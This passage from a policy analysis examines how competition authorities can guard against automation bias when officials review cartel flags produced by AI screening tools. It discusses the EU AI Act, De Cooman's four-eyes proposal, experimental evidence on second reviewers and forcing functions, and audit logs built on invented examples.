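As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but gave providers and users of systems already in use by public authorities until 2 August 2030. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A delay would make little difference to most competition authorities if their screens are not high-risk. From February 2025 the Act also required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, whether or not the system was high-risk. The same proposal would replace this duty with a task for governments and the Commission to encourage such training.

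A university that uses AI to grade students therefore falls under rules written with automation bias in mind, while an authority that uses it to choose companies for a possible raid probably does not. One argument for this distinction is that a wrong grade can harm someone who has no means of challenging it, whereas a large company can hire lawyers. But small firms also bid for public contracts, and cartel cases often involve individuals. The Brazilian investigation that began with Cérebro's flags led to proceedings against 43 people. Reviewers are also probably just as likely to defer to a score about a construction firm as to one about a student.

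### A Canadian rule based on impact

Canada's federal government instead bases the requirement for a human decision on a system's likely impact. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments must rate each system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV, considering people's rights, their health, and economic interests, including those of businesses. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, but the system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels.

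A dawn raid is difficult to reverse, so by this logic a person should make the decision to raid, whether the target is an individual or a company. However, the directive deals mainly with decisions about people and businesses that use government services, and it is uncertain how far it would apply to secret screening for cartels. Applying it would also change little in practice, because competition authorities already leave the decision to a person. An official who approved every flag without opening the file would still satisfy the rule that a person must make the final decision.

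## Review by a second, independent official

De Cooman proposes a four-eyes principle to make sure that a person really decides what to do about a flag. He uses the term for any arrangement in which one official must approve both another official's decision and the reasons for it. Someone outside the investigating team would check whether the team had relied too heavily on the flag.

### De Cooman's argument

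De Cooman argues that an independent team should check how investigators use the screen. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but he agrees with critics who consider awareness too weak a safeguard and want proof that officials did not over-rely on the software. Some authorities separate investigation from fining, which he believes cures tunnel vision. He sees over-reliance on a flag as a similar problem that calls for a similar solution.

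The claim about separation is plausible, and Wils's work on prosecutorial bias is consistent with it. But De Cooman supports it with legal scholars' opinions and does not compare decisions made with and without separation.

The case for a second reviewer is weaker for over-reliance than for tunnel vision. An investigator develops tunnel vision by being too close to a case, and a colleague who has never worked on it doesn't have that attachment. But reviewers often rely too much on a score because they know little about the market and have only an hour to spend, so a newcomer to the case may rely on it more. The hotline staff in Allegheny County probably corrected wrong scores because they knew things about the family that someone new to the case would not have known.

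### France, Belgium and the Commission

In France, an Investigation Service decides whether to open a case, gathers the evidence, sends the firms formal charges and writes a final report. A separate Board then hears the firms and decides the case. Belgium has had a similar split since 2013. Its Auditorat investigates and drafts a decision, and its Competition College decides whether to penalise the firms, using the draft's reasons or its own. De Cooman expects a four-eyes rule to be easy to introduce in both countries, because the Board or the College could examine how the investigators used the screen.

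However, both bodies receive a case after the investigation is over, long after any dawn raid. They could still stop a case that began with a badly judged flag, and investigators who expect this check may take more care, but neither body could undo the raid. If the Board approved the use of the flag before the raid, its members would already have endorsed the suspicion by the final hearing. That would weaken the separation De Cooman values, unless different members handled the approval and the hearing.

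The Belgian College's review may also be too narrow. In a 2014 case on the wholesale electricity market, the College said it meant only to check whether the auditor's data were accurate, consistent, complete and reliable. The bid data behind a false flag usually pass all these tests, because the mistake is in what the investigator concluded from them.

The European Commission has no such split, and De Cooman thinks it unlikely to adopt one. He would instead give the job to the Commission's hearing officer, who protects firms' procedural rights in competition cases. Before the Commission created this post in 1982, the director in charge of a case generally presided over the hearing at which the firms defended themselves. In 1994 the hearing officer gained the power to settle disputes over deadlines and access to the file, and in 2011 the role expanded to cover the investigation phase, including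 dawn raids. Other lawyers have suggested also letting the hearing officer control the legality of inspections. Under De Cooman's plan, the Commission would still choose its cases and make the final decisions.

A hearing officer could act before the raid, which is an advantage over a check at the end. But firms can't complain about a raid they don't know is planned, so the officer would have to examine each planned raid without waiting for a complaint. A firm that later objected to the investigation might also have to complain to the official who had approved it.

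The reviewer would need statistical as well as legal skills. A procedural lawyer is well placed to compare an inspection order with the evidence, year by year. In the Michelin case, this comparison might have shown that the Commission had found no suspicious statements from the earlier period. Judging whether investigators gave a score of 0.9 too much weight takes statistical knowledge, including a rough idea of the base rate.

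### Whether two people make fewer errors than one

De Cooman's proposal depends on a second person catching errors that the first person makes with automation. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested this with flight crews. De Cooman cites three of their papers, published from 1998 to 2001, in a footnote about automation bias but does not discuss their findings.

An experiment described in Skitka's NASA report compared 48 two-person crews of students with 48 students working alone, using the same kind of simulated flight as the earlier experiment. In the crews, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the display and worked through multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong prompts. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either figure.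 The journal article on the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also reports that teams and individuals were equally likely to miss events.

The same experiment supports De Cooman's view that awareness is not enough. Before the flights, some participants learned that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, what errors this causes and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59 wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.84 for participants who received the standard instructions. But they still followed 43% of the wrong prompts and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Ordering participants to verify every prompt did not reliably help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. The training still helped more than adding a second person, which did not reduce either kind of error.

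This is weak evidence against having a second official review flags at a competition authority. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit, and the co-pilots worked at the same time as the pilots while also doing arithmetic. An official who reviews a file a week later, with no other task, might do better.

Later experiments suggest why the co-pilots helped so little. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people supervise a simulated chemical plant, where they could check each of 144 automated decisions against the raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those who believed a partner was also checking fully checked 85. Two partners fully checked 125 between them, not significantly more than one person working alone.

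In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the task of monitoring automation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. This social loafing may be avoidable. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

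Other experiments are more favourable to second reviewers. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search imitation mammograms for a rare letter E hidden among visual noise and similar-looking Fs. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently. Individuals found 40%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for individuals.

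In a further experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but this was not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds of people working alone. In the last quarter of the task, when the marks stopped but targets remained, pairs found 67% of the targets and individuals 36%. Seeing a partner's work therefore did not ruin the second check. However, in an earlier study that Cymek describes, people were also doing other tasks, and second inspectors who saw the first result checked far less. An official with several open cases is probably closer to that situation.

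Results from hospitals are mixed. According to Cymek's review, some studies found that double reading of mammograms detected slightly more cancers, one found no difference, and another found that false alarms outweighed the gain. Interview studies of nurses and doctors who double-check drug doses describe people feeling less responsible, neglecting the check when short of time and deferring to authority.

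### When both officials must agree

Cymek's pairs succeeded if either person found the target, but under a four-eyes rule a case goes ahead only if both officials approve it. A second approver at a competition authority would therefore mainly stop wrong flags, but would also drop some correct ones, whereas a second reader in a hospital mainly reduces misses and adds false alarms.

How many wrong flags the second official stops depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example, 170 of the 1,640 flags are correct. Suppose the first official forwards 80% of the correct flags and 30% of the wrong ones, a total of 577. An independent second official approves the forwarded flags at the same rates. A second official who finds the same features persuasive as the first did approves 95% of the correct flags and 80% of the wrong ones. All of these rates are invented.

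| Who reviews the flags | Correct flags approved | Wrong flags approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer only | 136 | 441 | 24% |
| First reviewer and an independent second official | 109 | 132 | 45% |
| First reviewer and a second official who shares most of her errors | 129 | 353 | 27% |

The independent official removes 70% of the wrong flags that reach her, while the other removes only 20%. Yet either review would produce a file with two signatures, and a court or director might give both files the same weight.

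The second official never sees the 34 correct flags that the first reviewer dropped, so she cannot recover them. The authority could also require her approval before the first reviewer drops a flag, but she would then have 1,063 more files to read.

### What independence would require

Two officials can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. In the Harvard test of base-rate neglect, the chance that two randomly chosen participants were both wrong was about two in three. Two competition officials who both ignore the base rate will both overrate a score of 0.9, even if they work in separate departments.

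Agreement between the two officials is also weaker support for their conclusion if they look at the same evidence, such as the narrow spread of bids that caused the flag. The second official's review adds more if she asks for the worksheets used to prepare the bids.

The first reviewer's opinion can also influence the second official. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. A second official is therefore most likely to check less carefully after a respected senior investigator, so that investigator's rare mistakes are the most likely to get through.

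De Cooman's definition makes this hard to avoid, since nobody can approve a statement of reasons without reading it. The authority could have the second official first study the tender file and write down her own estimate, ideally without seeing the score, and only then read her colleague's reasons. If the two estimates differed widely, the officials would have to find out why.

A joint meeting is a poor substitute for separate judgements. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a widely used risk-scoring program. Some decided alone, and others had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. The groups followed the program's advice more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. In the chats, members used the advice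 as a starting point and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on the program less but were no more accurate.

A second opinion can also make people more sceptical of advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In two experiments with 944 participants, some always saw another opinion beside the AI's recommendation. They followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones, and their overall accuracy did not improve. In a third experiment, participants could choose when to ask for another opinion. Some of those who asked became less likely to follow wrong recommendations and did not reject more correct ones, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. The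 participants were online workers who could ignore the second opinion, so the results apply only loosely to review by a second official whose approval is required.

### Devil's advocates and new decision-makers

The Commission has used internal critics since long before it screened earnings calls. In 2002 an EU court annulled three of its merger prohibitions within a few months. WilmerHale's *After Three Losses, Super Mario Strikes Back* describes how the court portrayed a poorly organised process, with carelessly compiled evidence and hasty decisions. In its judgment on the merger of the electrical equipment makers Schneider and Legrand, the court found "several obvious errors, omissions and contradictions" in the economic reasoning, according to the Centre for European Reform's *A credible competition process*.

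The competition commissioner, Mario Monti, responded by having other officials review the case teams' work. The Lawyer's *Marriage vows* reports that a panel of experienced officials would examine every merger that reached an in-depth investigation. LESI's *Commentary on New EU Competition Rules* (2024), which was written around 2003 and posted online later, reports that the Commission planned to extend these "devil's advocate" panels to all the work of its competition department.

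A devil's advocate has an advantage over an ordinary second approver because her job is to argue against the case, so she has to look for innocent explanations. The desk checks that Huber and Imhof propose do not include that search. But outsiders cannot easily evaluate the Commission's panels, because it generally does not disclose its peer-review documents. Even a fall in court defeats after 2003 would be hard to attribute to the panels. The Commission appointed its first Chief Economist, with a staff of about ten, in the same reforms, and it may have become more cautious after losing three times in a row.

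The UK's Competition and Markets Authority changes decision-makers partway through a case. One senior official decides whether to send the firms formal charges, and a case decision group made up of other people then rules on whether the firms broke the law. If the group closed cases, that would be evidence that the change makes a difference, but a low number of closures would not prove that it makes none, because an official who expects a sceptical group may drop weak cases before sending charges. Like the French Board, the group takes over long after the authority has decided what to do about a flag.

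### When a second review is worth its cost

De Cooman accepts that his proposal would lengthen proceedings, but thinks the extra time is worthwhile if it prevents a court from annulling a raid. A few days' delay would hardly matter in a case that takes years to reach the searches, as Brazil's did, but it could matter if the authority had reason to think the firms were about to destroy evidence.

Reviewing all 577 forwarded flags in the example, at half a day each, would take one person about 16 months. It might also do more harm than good. The independent official in the table prevents 309 needless steps but also blocks 27 useful ones, so her review is worthwhile only if the good done by a useful step is less than about 11 times the harm done by a needless one. In the earlier example, this ratio was 20 for a desk check and 1 for a raid. An authority would therefore do better to let one reviewer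 decide on desk checks and require a second approval only for raids, which are also far fewer.

Small authorities may struggle to find an independent reviewer. In a unit like Austria's, with four ICT experts, the only colleague who understands the screen may be the one who built it or suggested the case. An authority could ask a counterpart in another country to lend a reviewer, if confidentiality rules allow it. That reviewer would be independent of the team but would probably know little about the local market.

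Adding reviewers also makes each one feel less responsible. In its article on Monti's reforms, WilmerHale warned that extra layers of review would add bureaucracy and risk power struggles, and counted six bodies that would have a say in future merger cases. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews do worse. If a team leader, a legal service and a director already review a raid order, the authority might therefore gain more by making one of them personally responsible for checking the flag than by adding a fourth reviewer.

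## Changing how flags are shown, sampled and recorded

An authority can change what a reviewer sees, when she sees it and what she has to write down, instead of adding a second official. Researchers have tested several such changes, though not on competition staff, and some had unwanted effects.

### A first judgement before the score

An authority can reduce anchoring by hiding the score until the reviewer has formed her own view. She reads the tender file, records a probability of collusion and a provisional decision, and then unlocks the score. She can then revise her answers, but the software keeps her first entry.

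*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test of this idea. In it, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Each of these is a "cognitive forcing function", a device that makes people think before they accept advice.

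On meals where the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without the AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% with a forcing device, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three devices did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that making a first judgement works better than a simple pause. Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so people who had to think first probably rejected more of the good suggestions. Forcing would therefore suit an authority better if most of its flags were wrong than if most were right.

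Later experiments examined timing more closely. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect help did more damage when people received it before making their own judgement. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 290 people saw an anchor either before or after the background information for an estimate. Estimates were closer to the anchor when people saw it first. Their average distance from it was then 51% of the distance between the anchor and the true value, compared with 68% when the anchor came later. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.52, although its averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.8.

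Reviewers who see the score only after making a first judgement can still move towards it. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists moved about halfway from their earlier estimates to the AI's figure. Recording the first judgement does not prevent this shift, but it lets the authority measure it.

It may also keep reviewers willing to say they are unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people suspended judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Offering money for good answers raised the rate with advice only to 7%. The form for the first judgement should therefore let a reviewer answer that she cannot tell yet and name the document she would need.

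Writing down a first judgement takes only minutes, but it makes it easier to count the same bids twice, because the reviewer's estimate may already reflect the bids behind the score. An authority could initially withhold the bid figures as well as the score, so that the reviewer first judges only the outside evidence. A statistician could then combine her judgement with the screen's error rates. But she would see the bids late and might miss an oddity in them that the screen does not measure.

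### Unflagged cases in the same queue

Hiding the score achieves little if the reviewer knows that every file she receives was flagged. An authority can mix in unflagged tenders, chosen at random, and present all the files in the same format. She can then infer much less from receiving a file about whether the firms are suspect. She can also notice cartels that the screen missed, which should reduce omission errors.

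The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already does something similar with requests for an advance before the first payment of Universal Credit, a benefit. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee who decides on a high-risk request receives no risk rating and does not learn that the model referred it. DWP also sends staff requests from a random control group "to mitigate against human bias". In 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample.

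Hiding the ratings makes that comparison more credible, because staff who knew them might have rejected requests just for being rated high-risk. The figure still depends on employees' decisions, which do not prove fraud, and DWP does not estimate how much bias its safeguards remove.

The same data can expose faults in the model. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but that staff rejected the referred requests of both groups at about the same rate. The model also made more referrals for some age groups than for the comparison group, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct. DWP decided to retrain it. A competition authority could compare industries in the same way. If its screen flagged road builders more often than caterers, but reviewers who could not see the flags found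 less to suspect in the road builders' files, the authority would have a reason to retrain the screen.

DWP's checks delayed payment by a median of one day for the referred requests that staff approved. At a competition authority, checking random cases would mainly take up staff time, as long as the checks were limited to desk research. Demanding documents from randomly chosen firms would burden companies against which the authority had no evidence.

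An authority also needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many cartels a screen misses, because flagged cases include only those it caught. Suppose the authority in the example of 10,000 tenders checks 400 of the 8,360 unflagged ones, which takes one person most of a year at half a day each. Cartels rigged 30 of the 8,360, so the sample will contain one or two rigged tenders on average, with a 23% chance of containing none. If the authority finds none, it can be 95% confident only that the screen missed no more than about 60. It therefore couldn't rule out that the screen caught only 170 of 230 rigged tenders (74%), when it actually caught 170 of 200 (85%).

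This assumes that the check is always right. If it wrongly cast suspicion on only 1% of honest tenders, the sample would contain about four false suspects, probably more than the number of real ones. An authority could find more cartels for the same effort by sampling more heavily from tenders that scored just below the threshold, but it would have to adjust for this when estimating the total. It would also need to sample some tenders with very low scores, because these may include a kind of cartel that the screen cannot detect.

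DWP has a similar knowledge gap. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) quotes DWP's most senior official as telling a parliamentary committee that the department had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. The control group lets DWP compare the model with chance, but evidently does not give a precise count of the fraud that gets through.

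### Showing how often flags were right

An authority could counter base-rate neglect by printing the screen's track record beside each score, for example "of 200 past flags like this one, 20 proved right". Counts should work better than percentages, given Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's results.

There is little evidence that such a display would change decisions. The students in the flight experiment underestimated the aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong prompts. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who were also shown the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only its suggestion and explanation. Neither experiment tested showing people a record of past results, which might be more persuasive.

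To build the record, staff would have to follow up a random sample of flags, not just those they chose to pursue. A low figure could lead staff to dismiss every flag, so the display should also show the threshold for the next step, such as the 5% for a desk check in the earlier example.

### Writing down an innocent explanation

To counter confirmation bias, the authority could require the reviewer to write down the best innocent explanation, and the evidence that would distinguish it from collusion, before she requests any documents. For the five road builders with similar costs, she might write that they all buy bitumen from the same refinery. She would then have to estimate how often each piece of evidence would appear in a cartel case and in an honest one. The phone calls in the earlier example were almost as common among honest firms as among cartel members, so she would have more reason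 to look for the worksheets.

Medicine and aviation have long used similar devices, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why it might be wrong, though they often found the most effective methods frustrating. This sounds like the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but none of its three devices involved giving reasons against the AI's suggestion. If the paper is referring to that experiment, its description overstates the evidence for this rule.

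Requiring reviewers to write more can also lead them to accept more errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This half accepted more of the AI's errors than the other half but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. In a simple comparison it was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

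If an authority required reviewers to give an innocent explanation only when they wanted to pursue a flag, it would similarly encourage them to drop flags. A safer rule would require equal work for both decisions by making reviewers who drop a flag name the evidence that would have changed their minds. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct it. In a cartel unit, one person could decide whether to pursue a flag and another could write the memo that opens the case.

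### Explanations and training

Buçinca and colleagues designed their AI's explanations to resemble those of SHAP, the method Spain's BRAVA uses. The participants who did so badly when the AI's suggestions were wrong had seen these explanations. No group saw the suggestions without them, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped or did harm. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and do not examine its content.

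In cartel review, an explanation can serve a more modest purpose by showing the reviewer which evidence the flag is already based on, so that she does not count, for example, a narrow spread of bids twice. For this purpose, she needs the explanation only after she has made her first judgement.

Training about bias reduced commission errors in flight simulations but not omission errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases did. Training may be more useful if it covers how the software fails. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules, even though the rules were on every screen. A cartel reviewer can easily spot a mistyped bid, but may need training to recognize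 that Japan's limits on bids can make honest firms look like a cartel.

An authority might also choose its reviewers differently. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they overlooked fewer of its errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. In cartel work, that would mean dropping more correct flags. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems. The same may be true of data scientists who review flags from a screen they built.

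### Accountability for the steps taken

Rewards for correct answers have had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no difference. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, monetary stakes made people with AI advice more accurate because they overrode the advice more often. The £0.75 bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

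An authority could hardly reward cartel reviewers for being right anyway, since it may take years to learn whether a flag was correct and may never learn this for most dropped flags. It can, however, check immediately whether a reviewer recorded her estimate before unlocking the score and asked for evidence that could have cleared the firms. If she took these steps and dropped a flag that later proved correct, the authority should not blame her, because blame would give her a reason to forward every doubtful flag. None of these experiments tested this kind of accountability, and it could easily turn into box-ticking. A reviewer might paste "costs may have risen" into every file, so a supervisor would have to read a sample of the explanations.

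### Auditing the log

An authority could use the records from these safeguards to measure how seeing a score changes its reviewers' decisions. This invented log covers 200 flags from a screen for suspicious markets, and 40 of the flags proved to involve cartels. Reviewers decided whether to pursue or drop each flag before seeing its score, and again afterwards.

| True outcome | First judgement | Flags | Unchanged after the score | Changed after the score |
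|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Drop (correct) | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Honest | Pursue (incorrect) | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Cartel | Pursue (correct) | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Cartel | Drop (incorrect) | 18 | 9 | 9 |

After seeing the score, reviewers abandoned 31 of their 142 correct first judgements (22%) and corrected 13 of their 58 incorrect ones (also 22%), so the number of correct decisions fell from 142 to 124.

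The separate rows suggest that reviewers were better at telling good advice from bad than the two equal percentages imply. When they had first decided to drop a flag, the score changed their minds in half of the cartel cases and a quarter of the honest ones. Although accuracy fell, whether the score was useful depends on what pursuing a flag involves. The score led reviewers to pursue eight more cartels and 26 more honest tenders. At the ratios of good to harm used earlier, this is worthwhile for desk checks (20 to 1) but not for raids (1 to 1).

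This calculation needs the reviewers' first judgements. Beck and colleagues measure how many of an AI's errors people accept, and by that measure the reviewers accepted 66 of the 160 wrong flags (41%). But they had wanted to pursue 36 of those 66 before they saw a score, so the score cannot have caused those initial errors.

Some of the other 30 changes might also have happened without the score, because people sometimes change their minds when they reread a file. The authority could test this by asking reviewers to judge a random set of files twice without seeing the score. If reviewers switched from drop to pursue in 5% of the honest cases they had first judged correctly, rereading alone would account for six of the 30 changes.

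If an authority knew the outcomes only of the 96 flags that reviewers finally pursued, it would count 51 correct first judgements and find that reviewers had abandoned 30 of them, or 59% instead of 22%. It therefore has to follow up at least a random sample of the dropped flags too. The people who establish the outcomes should not know the score, or the same bias could affect the outcomes they record.

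Closed cases can provide faster feedback. An authority could remove the names from old tenders, some rigged and some probably honest, and add them to the review queue. Beck and colleagues suggest placing similar test items throughout a task. Including unflagged tenders in the log would reveal the opposite error, in which a reviewer suspects a cartel but drops the case after learning that the screen did not flag it.

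### Evidence before adoption

Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can make a flawed tool seem legitimate. The public feels protected because a person makes the decision, even if people are poor at correcting the tool. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for harm the tool causes. The Michelin judges, for example, relied partly on a human review without testing whether the flag had influenced it. The objection is weaker at the end of a cartel case, because an authority needs evidence beyond the flag to penalise a firm.

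Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. For a cartel screen, the evidence could come from an experiment in which staff judged closed tenders with and without the score. An authority could copy the design of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, using a pool of 64 listings balanced between reasonable and excessive prices. This balance gives researchers enough cases of each type, but most real flags are wrong, so an authority would have to reweight the results to match its own queue.

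May reaches a similar view of testing from the authority's side. He argues that management, not individual teams, should control the adoption of AI. Management should approve each use against agreed limits on risk, try it out where a failure can do little damage, and check that staff follow the rules, because an internal policy document is unlikely to succeed without such testing. May's article is mainly about generative AI, but his warning that staff may use AI tools unofficially is directly relevant to the log. A reviewer who asked a chatbot about a tender before recording her first judgement would already have an anchor, and the log would not show it.

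May suggests judging an intelligence tool by how many of its leads staff consider promising and how many result in investigations and successful enforcement. Neither measure would account for missed cartels, and the first would rise if reviewers accepted flags too readily. An authority that adopted his governance plan would therefore also need random cases and blind judgements. May also recommends that authorities share experience and perhaps tools. Sharing tests would help small units, since four people cannot provide enough judgements for a useful experiment.

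Public approval is harder to reconcile with secrecy, which screens need because a cartel that knew what they measured could adjust its bids. One compromise is independent review. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined whether DWP's model discriminated by nationality. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was satisfied with the safeguards, partly on the basis of classified information that it could not publish, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. A competition authority could give outsiders more evidence by publishing the design and error rates of its staff tests while keeping the screen's inputs secret.
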